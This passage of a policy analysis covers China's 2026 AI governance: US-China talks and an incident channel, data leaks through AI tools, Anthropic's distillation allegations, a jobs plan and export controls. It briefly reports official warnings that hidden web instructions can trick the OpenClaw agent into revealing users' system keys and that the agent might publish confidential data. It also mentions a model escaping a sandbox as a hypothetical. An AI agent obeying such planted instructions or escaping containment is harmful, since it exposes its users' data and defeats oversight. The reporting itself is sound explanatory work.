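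American officials described China's position more bluntly than Chinese officials did. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that China had "already rejected" a slower pace and that nobody could verify its promises. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In the remarks quoted by Reuters and PTI, Guo attacked the alarm and the confrontation but did not explicitly refuse to slow down. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an analysis for an American think tank, Lee (2026) noted that Trump had, oddly, sided with Beijing against restraint.

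### From the May summit to the September agreement

China and the United States had been discussing possible talks on AI since Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's forum attributed the momentum partly to Mythos, which had shifted discussion from abstract governance to cyber vulnerabilities. There was a small precedent in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little more had followed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rated China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low.

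Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic in May, according to Concordia AI. Some wrote that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue only in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

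ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts that both governments published after the summit. Both accounts describe a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

The two governments also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council wrote "AI" in the matching passage. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, so a negotiator could later argue that a break-in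 by an ordinary agent is not an "SI incident".

Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing when an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform, or whether Beijing would have had to report a Chinese model that escaped from a sandbox.

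A hotline also works only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement alone would produce "a channel rather than a process", because officials in many agencies have to do the continuing work.

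### The Shenzhen talks in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge of the technology. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings between rivals, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

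Bessent made the strongest claim the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and later said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

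These commitments have very different standing:

| Commitment | Form | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI, September | Written | Both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Written | Both governments |
| Exchange of testing methods, November | Speech, as an expectation | Bessent |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Television interview | Bessent |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Press conference | Trump |
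| AI remains under human control, November | State media account of Xi's remarks | Xinhua |

Press reports of the military agreement rest on Bessent's interview, and the White House did not answer a request for comment before Frudd published his account. Bessent also described the rule in two ways, as covering any military decision and as covering major actions. The second version might allow an AI to select and strike a single target without approval. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Meanwhile, the United States is expanding its autonomous forces and announced a new military command for them in September.

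Xinhua's version was milder. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The sentence Rediff quotes does not mention the military, and Xi had been saying much the same since July.

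## 2026: regulators pursue data leaking through AI tools

In 2026, Chinese officials also worried about where information goes after someone enters it into an AI tool. In March, government offices and state companies received notices restricting the AI agent OpenClaw. The Ministry of State Security publicised the case of a researcher who had leaked secrets through AI software. In September, the CAC reportedly began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Anthropic had accused of secretly passing their users' requests to its model, Claude.

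### How an AI tool leaks data

The simplest leak happens when someone pastes a document into a chatbot. The text goes to the provider's servers, and the provider may keep a copy. If those servers are abroad, Chinese regulators have little power over what happens to the text.

An agent can also leak files that its user never meant to share. On 10 March the national internet emergency centre explained how this could happen with OpenClaw, according to HK01's *OpenClaw被指藏多個安全風險 官方發布「國家級風險提示」*. Instructions hidden in a web page can trick the agent into revealing the keys to the user's system. A malicious plug-in can also steal them, or install a program that lets the attacker control the computer.

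AI tools can leak data without an attacker. Two days later a research centre under MIIT warned that OpenClaw might misread an instruction and publish a factory's confidential production data on the internet, according to Sing Tao Headline's *OpenClaw｜工信部发布应用风险声明 提出用「龙虾」六大安全建议* (2026). A Beijing newspaper commentary in June used the term "unfelt leaks" (无感泄密) for leaks that happen before anyone notices a risk.

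### The cases officials publicised

In a notice for people starting new jobs, the Ministry of State Security described a researcher, "Xiao Li", who used an AI application to help write a report. Li uploaded core data and experimental results as source material, which exposed classified information, and was later disciplined. The ministry treated the case as a careless breach of existing rules, alongside those of an employee who chatted about a secret project at a colleague's home and an official who posted the first page of a classified document on social media.

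Baomiguan (保密观), a WeChat account about protecting secrets, publicised two cases on 23 June, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In one, a government employee called "Xiao Wang" used a popular open-source AI tool to analyse internal files without a security review. Someone at a foreign internet address read and downloaded the files from Wang's computer, which was online and had no password. A password might have prevented the leak, so the case shows poor computer security as much as a danger of AI. The other case closely resembles the ministry's story about Li and may be the same one.

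In these accounts, officials gave no institutions or product names. Outsiders therefore can't verify the cases or estimate how common such leaks are.

The ministry advised staff never to process classified information with AI tools on the internet or on any system not meant for secrets, which rules out Chinese chatbots as well as foreign ones. Government offices could still use AI for other work, and in a headline that June Beijing Daily urged them to stay out of forbidden areas and otherwise use it within the rules. According to UDN, on 17 May the ministry called the heads of government bodies, companies and other organisations the "first person responsible" for secrecy, and complained that some staff still thought the job meant locking up files.

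In his September article on AI risks, Chen Yixin, the minister, wrote that some Chinese users lacked security awareness and had caused large-scale leaks by processing sensitive information with foreign AI products, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He also warned that AI-powered web crawlers and profiling systems could help foreign intelligence agencies collect state data and trade secrets, as Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reported. The press accounts of his article contain no figures for the leaks.

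### Resellers of foreign models

Many Chinese developers want American models that the makers do not offer in China. "AI relay platforms" sell them access to many Chinese and foreign models through a single service. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, described these platforms as a grey market.

On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned that these platforms store what their customers type, and that some resell it to AI developers as training data. Some also swap the model a customer has chosen for a cheaper one. According to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, the ministry added that some platforms send customers' input to foreign servers without the legally required security assessment, and that this could expose even state secrets.

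Three months later, Anthropic described much the same trade in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained models on conversations bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries between users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The ministry and Anthropic have little reason to help each other, so their similar accounts are good evidence that the trade exists.

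### Limits on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent written by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It clears inboxes, books restaurants and checks travellers in for flights. To do this, it needs wide access to its user's files and accounts. Chinese users adopted it quickly and referred to using it as "raising lobsters", after its mascot. By 13 March officials had counted about 23,000 active installations in China that were reachable from the internet, out of more than 200,000 worldwide, according to HK01's *中國官方稱OpenClaw互聯網資產爆發式增長 再發布安全風險預警*.

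That month, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report, based this on people who asked not to be named. The notices differed:

- Some banned certain employees from installing the software on office computers, and on personal phones that use the company's network.
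- Others required only approval beforehand.
- Several told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, who could have it checked and removed.

One source said a ban also covered the families of military personnel. MIIT and the agency that supervises state companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* goes further than the evidence, since some offices could still ask for permission.

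Most of the public advice was about using OpenClaw safely. MIIT, through its vulnerability database, recommended that users run the latest official version, keep it off the open internet and give it as few permissions as possible. On 17 March the Ministry of State Security issued a "lobster-raising" safety manual, which UDN's *OpenClaw爆紅 陸國安部發布「龍蝦」安全養殖手冊* summarises. The ministry listed data theft among four main risks and advised users to encrypt sensitive data, but it also described the agent as a "digital employee" that could be useful if people controlled it.

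Meanwhile, local governments were paying companies to build on the same software. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications. Officials were therefore trying to keep the agent away from state data without slowing its spread elsewhere. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told Bloomberg that adoption of such tools was outpacing regulators, although they usually react to new technology extraordinarily quickly.

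### The Claude Code "backdoor"

Chinese developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, although Anthropic does not allow people in China to use it. On 8 July MIIT's vulnerability database warned of a "security backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The software could send users' location and identifiers linked to their identity to remote servers without their consent, according to The Standard's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

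Anthropic had already acknowledged the feature, which users had discovered about a week earlier. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reported that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the product, called it an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Anthropic removed the feature on 1 July. After the official warning, the company replied that it had never authorised users in China (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

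The two sides agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about how to describe them. Collecting identifying data without consent is a reasonable ground for a warning, but the complaint published in the database concerned information about users, not the contents of their files. The officials advised people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one, so they were not banning the tool.

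Alibaba went further and barred its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July. It classed the program as high-risk software and told staff to switch to its own agent, Qoder, according to Exame's *China alerta para risco de segurança no Claude Code, da Anthropic* (2026). Alibaba had a commercial reason for the ban as well as a security one. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had told the US Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba was behind the largest known distillation attack on Claude, but Alibaba denied this.

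### The distillation dispute

Distillation is a normal technique when a developer has the right to use the stronger model. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, the covert copying of a model's abilities on an industrial scale. It argues that the copier gains those abilities for a fraction of the cost, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the copy.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation, according to The Decoder, and in the September report it accused seven. On 8 September American law enforcement and intelligence agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies and suggested that Beijing might have known, the Russian agency Sputnik reported. The agencies warned that distillation could strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

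| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Alleged handling of users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | None alleged |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Sent live requests to Claude: almost 300,000 in ten days |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Sent live requests to Claude; no count |
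| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | None alleged |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Fed saved conversations to Claude |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Apparently ran a reseller to collect them |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | Bought them from data vendors |

The counts cover periods of different lengths, so they do not show how fast the activity grew. They are Anthropic's figures, and only Anthropic holds the full records behind them.

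Anthropic faces a charge of inconsistency because it agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement weakens its moral position on unauthorised training data, but has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories sent their users' data abroad.

### The rerouted requests

Beijing was alarmed by Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot had silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. These customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly saved at least part of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

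DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Anthropic did not accuse DeepSeek of forwarding conversations from its popular chatbot app.

An exchange is any request to Claude together with the answer, so the totals can include prompts that a laboratory wrote itself to gather training material. The only count of rerouted requests is almost 300,000, for Moonshot. If Moonshot had kept up that rate from May to July, it would have forwarded about 2.8 million requests, roughly 12% of its 23 million exchanges. Some news coverage confused rerouted requests with total exchanges. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, for instance, presented both companies' totals as rerouted traffic.

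Even a small number of requests could contain damaging material. Anthropic gave five examples.

| Laboratory | User | What reached Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Someone probably linked to the Chinese military | Surveillance data on one person, drawn from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites, defence electronics institutes and a large state company |
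| Moonshot | An engineer building a system for a large state company | Internal code and working login credentials of several major Chinese companies |
| DeepSeek | Engineers working on a city police force's case-management system | Requests about a tool that checks a person's movements against police records by national ID number |
| DeepSeek | An employee of a Chinese technology company | The specifications, organisation and goals of a flagship AI programme |
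| DeepSeek | An IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry | Working credentials for a Russian government database |

In the police example, Anthropic described the tool that the engineers built but did not say whether the requests contained real police records or only the code to search them. The link to the military in the first row is Anthropic's assessment.

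Beijing had reason to fear that the material would not stay with Anthropic. The company's investigators had evidently studied the requests closely enough to describe them in public. Anthropic wrote in the report's introduction that it had shared intelligence from its cases with authorities "where appropriate", but did not specify whether this included anything from these five cases.

The allegation also undermined the simplest official remedy, which was to avoid foreign AI products. Chen had blamed people who chose those products, but these users had chosen Chinese ones. If Anthropic is right, an engineer who used only Chinese tools could still have sent a state company's credentials to Anthropic.

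### The CAC's inquiry

Anthropic published its report on 10 September. Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating. The regulator had summoned representatives of all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to both companies' offices to interview senior executives and staff and judge how serious any violations were, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). Officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

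Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but was reportedly not the focus of the investigation. Jing Yang, who co-reported the story for The Information, said the examples in Anthropic's report had drawn the regulator to DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models, which would bring knowledge into China, whereas the CAC's task is to control the data that leaves.

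The treatment of Xiaomi fits this explanation. Anthropic accused the company of feeding saved conversations to Claude, including the names and contact details of hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages. Many of them had reached Xiaomi's model through services popular in the United States and Europe, and Anthropic gave no example involving the Chinese state. If the CAC had mainly wanted to protect users' privacy, Xiaomi would have been an obvious third target. The CAC's reported choice of targets suggests that it cared most about Chinese state and corporate secrets.

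The inquiry is also compatible with the American agencies' suspicion that Beijing knew about distillation. Officials could have tolerated the copying of American models without realising that Chinese users' data was going to the United States.

### Which laws could apply

The press reports mention only a possible breach of China's data security laws. Several rules could fit the alleged conduct:

- **Important data.** Sending it abroad requires a CAC assessment, but DeepSeek and Moonshot might answer that nobody had told them their users' requests contained any, which would excuse them under the 2024 rules.
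- **Personal information.** People who did not know that their requests were going to a foreign company cannot have given the informed consent that the law usually requires.
- **The chatbot rules.** The 2023 Interim Measures forbid providers from unlawfully passing users' input to others, which is close to what Anthropic described.
- **State secrets.** The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, obliges every organisation and citizen to protect state secrets and makes any act that endangers them punishable.

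The last of these could also apply to the users. The person with the Chengdu footage and the engineers on the police system had given sensitive work to a commercial AI service before anyone forwarded it. If the material was classified, they had broken the rule against using online AI tools, regardless of which model processed it.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also presses Washington to protect America's lead in AI, and it was preparing to go public when it published the report. Outsiders cannot inspect its logs, but the accusations are specific enough for the CAC to check against records at the two laboratories. The reported visits suggest that officials considered the accusations plausible, though not that they had confirmed them.

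The evidence for the inquiry itself is weaker because it comes from one report in The Information, which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Later articles by The Standard, Sputnik, Asianet Newsable and Stan repeat that report, and Stan noted that her publication had not verified it independently.

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly by 22 September. The foreign ministry's best-known reply, on 9 September, came before Anthropic's report and did not address rerouted data. The spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to American accusations of distillation by attributing China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. She asked Washington to stop making groundless accusations and smearing China, according to Sputnik. If The Information is right, the CAC was taking an American company's accusations seriously within two weeks of that reply.

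When Stan reported on 22 September, the inquiry was still open and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. The DiDi review took more than a year to end in a fine, so a quick result would have been unusual. State-backed institutions still joined DeepSeek's next funding round in October.

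## October 2026: the State Council's plan for AI and employment

On 23 October 2026, a month after the reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, the State Council published guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks in six areas. It told officials to assess the risk to jobs when they review certain AI projects, and encouraged employers to warn workers before replacing them on a large scale. The guidelines contain no new legal duty for companies, no penalty and no new fund for people who lose their jobs.

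### An instruction to officials

The General Office of the State Council addressed the document, dated 16 October, to provincial governments and central ministries. It takes the form of opinions, like the AI+ programme. The human resources ministry had promised the policy but can't give orders to other ministries. Because the State Council issued the text itself, it could also instruct the agencies that promote AI.

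The guidelines fill in part of a five-year employment plan from June. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* picked out that plan's instruction to track how AI creates and destroys work. The October tasks fall into six areas, which Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists in English:

- creating jobs through AI;
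- adopting AI in ways that protect employment;
- improving workers' digital skills;
- improving employment services;
- strengthening labour rights and social insurance;
- monitoring job losses and responding to them.

The AI+ initiative has deadlines and numerical targets, but none of the plan's 18 tasks has either. Provincial officials therefore have targets to meet for spreading AI but none for protecting jobs.

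| Measure | Who has to act | Money or penalty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-risk assessment | Officials who review projects | None named | Instruction to officials |
| Control of AI's pace in labour-intensive industries | Officials, none named specifically | None named | Instruction to officials |
| Advance notice and a "buffer period" | Employers | None | Encouragement |
| AI training | Local governments, schools, companies | Existing subsidised courses | Voluntary for workers |
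| Unemployment benefits | Social insurance offices | Existing unemployment insurance | Entitlement for insured workers only |
| Pensions and injury cover for gig workers | Governments, and workers who choose to join | No new subsidy named | Encouragement and a pilot scheme |
| Action against abuse of algorithms at work | Regulators | Penalties in existing laws | Existing laws bind employers |
| Early warning of job losses | Ministries and local governments | Research grants | Instruction to officials |

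Most of the financing the State Council names goes to employers. Eligible companies can get special loans for keeping or adding staff. The national AI investment fund, which had bought a stake in DeepSeek, is to support AI companies on commercial terms.

### Assessing the risk to jobs

If a logistics company wants to install robots that would leave work for 30 of its 100 warehouse parcel sorters, the permission it needs determines whether anyone assesses the effect on those workers.

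The State Council gave its firmest instruction for projects involving "market access" (市场准入), the rules on which businesses need official approval to enter an industry. If such a project might cause a "relatively large" shock to employment, officials must assess the risk to jobs while they review it. The departments concerned must also arrange help for workers who have to change jobs. For all other AI projects, officials carry out assessments "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际), which gives them wide discretion.

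A company that installs robots in a warehouse it already runs would probably not need a market-access review, so the looser rule would apply. Zhang and Fan (2026) write in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* that officials must assess job risks before approving high-impact AI projects, which is broader than the Chinese wording.

The State Council did not define a large shock or explain how to measure one. It also did not say what officials should do after a bad result, so they could refuse the project, ask for a slower schedule or merely prepare some training courses. Even so, in the legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查*, Zhang Ying (2026) considers the assessment the most substantial part of the document. Officials already have the power to hold up a project during a review, so detailed rules could turn the assessment into a real checkpoint.

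The idea dates from the AI+ Opinions of 2025. A proposal to the March parliament would have required large companies to submit employment impact reports, but the State Council did not adopt that requirement. Zhang Ying warns that officials will miss many job cuts if they rely on what companies choose to declare.

### Which industries should go slower

The State Council wants AI introduced first in jobs that are dangerous or short of labour. In labour-intensive industries, it wants officials to control the scope, intensity and pace of adoption cautiously and minimise the shock to workers.

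According to *China's AI Jobs Problem*, the newsletter Sinification's preview of a study of Chinese economists, no policymaking body of this rank had asked so clearly before for AI adoption to slow. But it adds that the government still strongly favours spreading AI, with more time for retraining. The official English summary is milder than the Chinese because Xinhua translated 减缓, which can also mean "slow down", as "mitigate".

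Either instruction could apply to the parcel company. Sorting employs many people, which calls for caution. But if the night shifts are hard to fill and heavy lifting causes injuries, the company can argue that its robots belong in the priority group. The State Council did not specify which instruction prevails when a job fits both.

Officials can control the pace most easily where a technology needs a permit. In *La mayor debilidad de China frente a la IA*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey reports that regulators stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences nationwide in spring 2026, after robotaxis in Wuhan failed on a large scale. Frey sees this as one of several signs that China is slowing AI down. But the immediate cause was a breakdown, so the case is better evidence that officials can stop a rollout than that they will do so to save jobs. A company that buys sorting robots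 probably needs no comparable licence, though local officials could still put pressure on it informally, for instance when it asks for land or a subsidy.

### Advance notice and the "buffer period"

The State Council encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期). During a large rollout of AI, they would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other posts or occupations. UDN opened its report by saying companies were required to explore such a system, but the verb in the Chinese text is "encourage" (鼓励).

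The State Council did not specify how long the period should last, whether workers should receive full pay during it or who counts as "affected". Suppose the parcel company gave the 70 unneeded sorters three months' warning after the robots started work, and paid each 6,000 yuan a month. It would spend 1.26 million yuan (about $187,000) on labour it no longer needed. A competitor that gave no warning would save that money. If an agency supplied half the sorters, the company could warn only its own employees and cancel the agency's contract.

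Existing labour law would still apply. Dismissing all 70 people at once would trigger the procedure for mass redundancies, which a large company could avoid by making smaller cuts.

Zhang Ying argues that courts would also have trouble catching such cuts, because judges examine the employer's stated reason for a dismissal. When three people with AI can do the work of ten, the post still exists. The employer can attribute each of the seven departures to poor performance or a reorganisation, and will usually win if it follows the right procedure. An employer that openly blames AI is more likely to lose. The buffer period could add to this problem, since a company that announces in advance that robots will replace its sorters gives them evidence to use in court.

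Following the guidelines could also help an employer. In the case of Wei, the Guangzhou designer, the court noted that the company had offered no training in the new software and had negotiated only severance. Zhang Ying advises companies to keep proof of genuine retraining, write a statement on jobs at the start of each AI project, and be able to explain the algorithms that rate their staff.

### Where the retrained workers would go

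The State Council relies heavily on training. Universities and vocational schools are to expand AI courses at an exceptional pace. Local governments are to offer graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed courses that match what AI employers need.

Officials counted more than 11 million subsidised training places in the main national programme in 2025, according to Huanqiu, and AI skills are one of the programme's five priorities for 2026. The June plan's target is 10 million a year, according to Zhang Ying, so officials could meet it with fewer places than in 2025, although they might move more of them into AI.

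JD.com, an online retailer with its own delivery network, announced a similar effort, the "Nirvana Plan", in June 2026. Under the plan, 700,000 front-line workers would attend more than 120 vocational schools in batches to learn to maintain and repair robots. But JD.com's robots are expected to need only about 10,000 maintenance workers, one for every 70 people trained. Zhang Ying doubts that the plan can be a model for others, because most employers have neither JD.com's cash nor its public profile.

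The government also hopes for new occupations. It added 72 to the official list in five years and another 11 in about the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Listing an occupation helps workers get certificates but doesn't create vacancies. Some of the new work may be short-lived. The State Council wants poorer inland regions to take on data labelling, in which people prepare and check material for AI models. Zhou, the Hangzhou supervisor, lost a related job to AI and had not found comparable work more than a year later, according to Zhang Ying.

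### Insurance, pay and algorithms

Some of the displaced sorters would probably end up delivering parcels or meals through an app. The State Council encourages such workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees, and plans to expand a pilot that insures them against injuries at work. But it does not mention a subsidy for their pension contributions, which workers without an employer normally have to pay in full. In January the human resources ministry promised to write rules on the basic rights of platform workers.

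Unemployment benefits are the only cash support specifically for people out of work. The State Council asks officials to pay them on time and in full, but only to people who had unemployment insurance. A sorter with a regular contract should qualify, but a self-employed courier replaced by a delivery robot usually would not.

The item on income distribution deals mainly with people who gain from AI. Companies are to develop pay systems suited to AI staff and to reward highly skilled people according to the value of their knowledge. The State Council also wants to use the "dividends" of AI to support employment and living standards, but proposes no tax, levy or fund to collect them.

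The guidelines are closer to enforceable law where they deal with algorithms. Regulators are to act against discrimination, fake job advertisements and invasions of privacy that result from misused algorithms, all of which existing laws cover. The State Council also asks for research into workers' rights when people and machines share tasks. It assigns no role to trade unions, but wants more use of AI in labour arbitration.

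### Early warning

Ministries are to share data on industry and employment, build regional models to detect trouble early, and run a special survey of the jobs that AI creates and replaces. The State Council also wants new research centres on AI and employment. Better figures could help settle the disagreement over AI's effect on job advertisements.

Officials must also add AI to their existing system for preventing mass unemployment and prepare contingency plans. The State Council set no threshold for activating a plan and did not promise to publish the survey. Companies have no duty to report that AI caused a job cut, so the parcel company could shrink its workforce through resignations and expired contracts without clearly alerting officials. They might notice only when many warehouses in the same city had done the same.

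### Economists, lawyers and the ministries

Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, supported the plan in Beijing Daily. He said AI's main ability is to replace people, whereas the internet's was to connect them, so the short-term shock could be severe. If the change is gradual, he said, workers can move to other industries and learn new skills. He warned against exaggerating the danger and expected tourism and modern services to provide many new jobs.

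Wei Qijia of the National Information Center, which is under the NDRC, suggested going further by regulating job losses that bring no corresponding benefit to society, according to Yicai Global. By that test, officials might accept robots that spare sorters from injuries but object to software that only lowers a company's wage bill. The State Council did not adopt this distinction, which would be hard to apply because lower costs can also mean lower prices.

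Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Lianhe Zaobao that if every company uses AI to cut costs, people will have less to spend and all companies will suffer. He did not rule out future official guidance on layoffs. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore said that new technology removes old jobs quickly, while new industries take time to appear. He thought the government could do more by slowing the replacement of workers than by trying to predict those industries.

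On 10 October, shortly before the guidelines came out, Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources, announced an initiative to promote employment in response to AI. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department director at the NDRC, promised stronger monitoring and a social insurance system better suited to changing kinds of work. Wang also wanted to add data labellers and model trainers to the national list of occupations. In these press accounts, neither official announced new money or new duties for employers. Zhang Ying expects guidance from the two agencies and local rules to make the assessments a compliance requirement within one or two years.

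### Work or welfare

The plan reflects a long-standing preference for keeping people in work over paying them benefits. In its June employment plan, the State Council calls employment the most basic part of people's livelihood, treats preventing mass unemployment as its bottom line, and promises at least one job in every household where nobody works.

Garcia-Herrero, the Natixis economist, thinks people will need some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Frey argues that China's government cannot credibly promise to keep people who lose their jobs out of poverty, because public social spending is barely 10% of GDP. Historically, he says, such promises have sped up the adoption of technology by giving workers less reason to resist it. South Korea and Taiwan suppressed independent unions while they industrialised, but they could offer factory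 jobs and rising living standards in return. China is asking for patience while its growth slows and many young people can't afford a home.

Cost is the main difficulty with a basic income. Paying 500 yuan ($74) a month to each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost 8.4 trillion yuan a year, or about 6% of GDP. That would raise social spending by more than half, and 500 yuan would replace only a small part of a sorter's wage. With urban unemployment at about 5%, most of the money would go to people who had not lost a job.

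Many of the economists in Sinification's study doubt that the government has the money for large-scale retraining or broader social insurance. One proposal is to create "skills accounts" that the state, employers and workers would all pay into. The study also found that the growing number of gig workers makes wider insurance more urgent and more expensive.

The labour economist Cai Fang has proposed a middle course between the government's plan and a universal payment. In June he argued on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, for living wages, pensions for all older people with no prior contributions required, and a stronger minimum living allowance that borrows from the idea of basic income. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) translates and summarises his case. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*,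 Cai also called for reform of household registration, which ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. The Party evidently allows discussion of broader support like this, despite Xi's dislike of "welfarism".

Whether the government's approach is adequate will depend largely on how fast AI replaces workers. If the parcel company's competitors install robots over ten years, many sorters will retire or find other work, and courses and insurance may be enough for the rest. If they all install them within two years, thousands of people will compete for a few maintenance jobs, and many will move into delivery work without unemployment insurance. Cai's stronger minimum allowance could reach those people for much less money than a basic income, but the October plan contains only existing benefits.

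## October to December 2026: export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a very large or top-ranked model abroad. Foreigners could still use such models online, and developers could still publish them after a quick procedure. The public had until 15 November to comment, but a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

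### From the July talks to the October draft

In July the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of advanced AI abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The limits could cover models, training data and chip designs, as TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported. Officials were also considering controls on foreign takeovers, especially of companies that make AI agents. They had not decided, and it was unclear whether the rules would apply to models already available overseas, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

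All three accounts summarise one Financial Times report. The ministry confirmed the consultation in general terms in its October answers to reporters, saying it had heard the main companies' suggestions before drafting. The companies may have won a concession, because the October draft does not restrict foreigners' online use of Chinese models, but no account shows what they asked for.

The ministries are using the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, to which they added TikTok-style recommendation technology in 2020. Chinese companies may export most technology freely once they have filed the contract, but they need a licence for "restricted" technology and may not export "prohibited" technology at all. Recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted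 from Export* (2025) took the battery additions of July 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that field.

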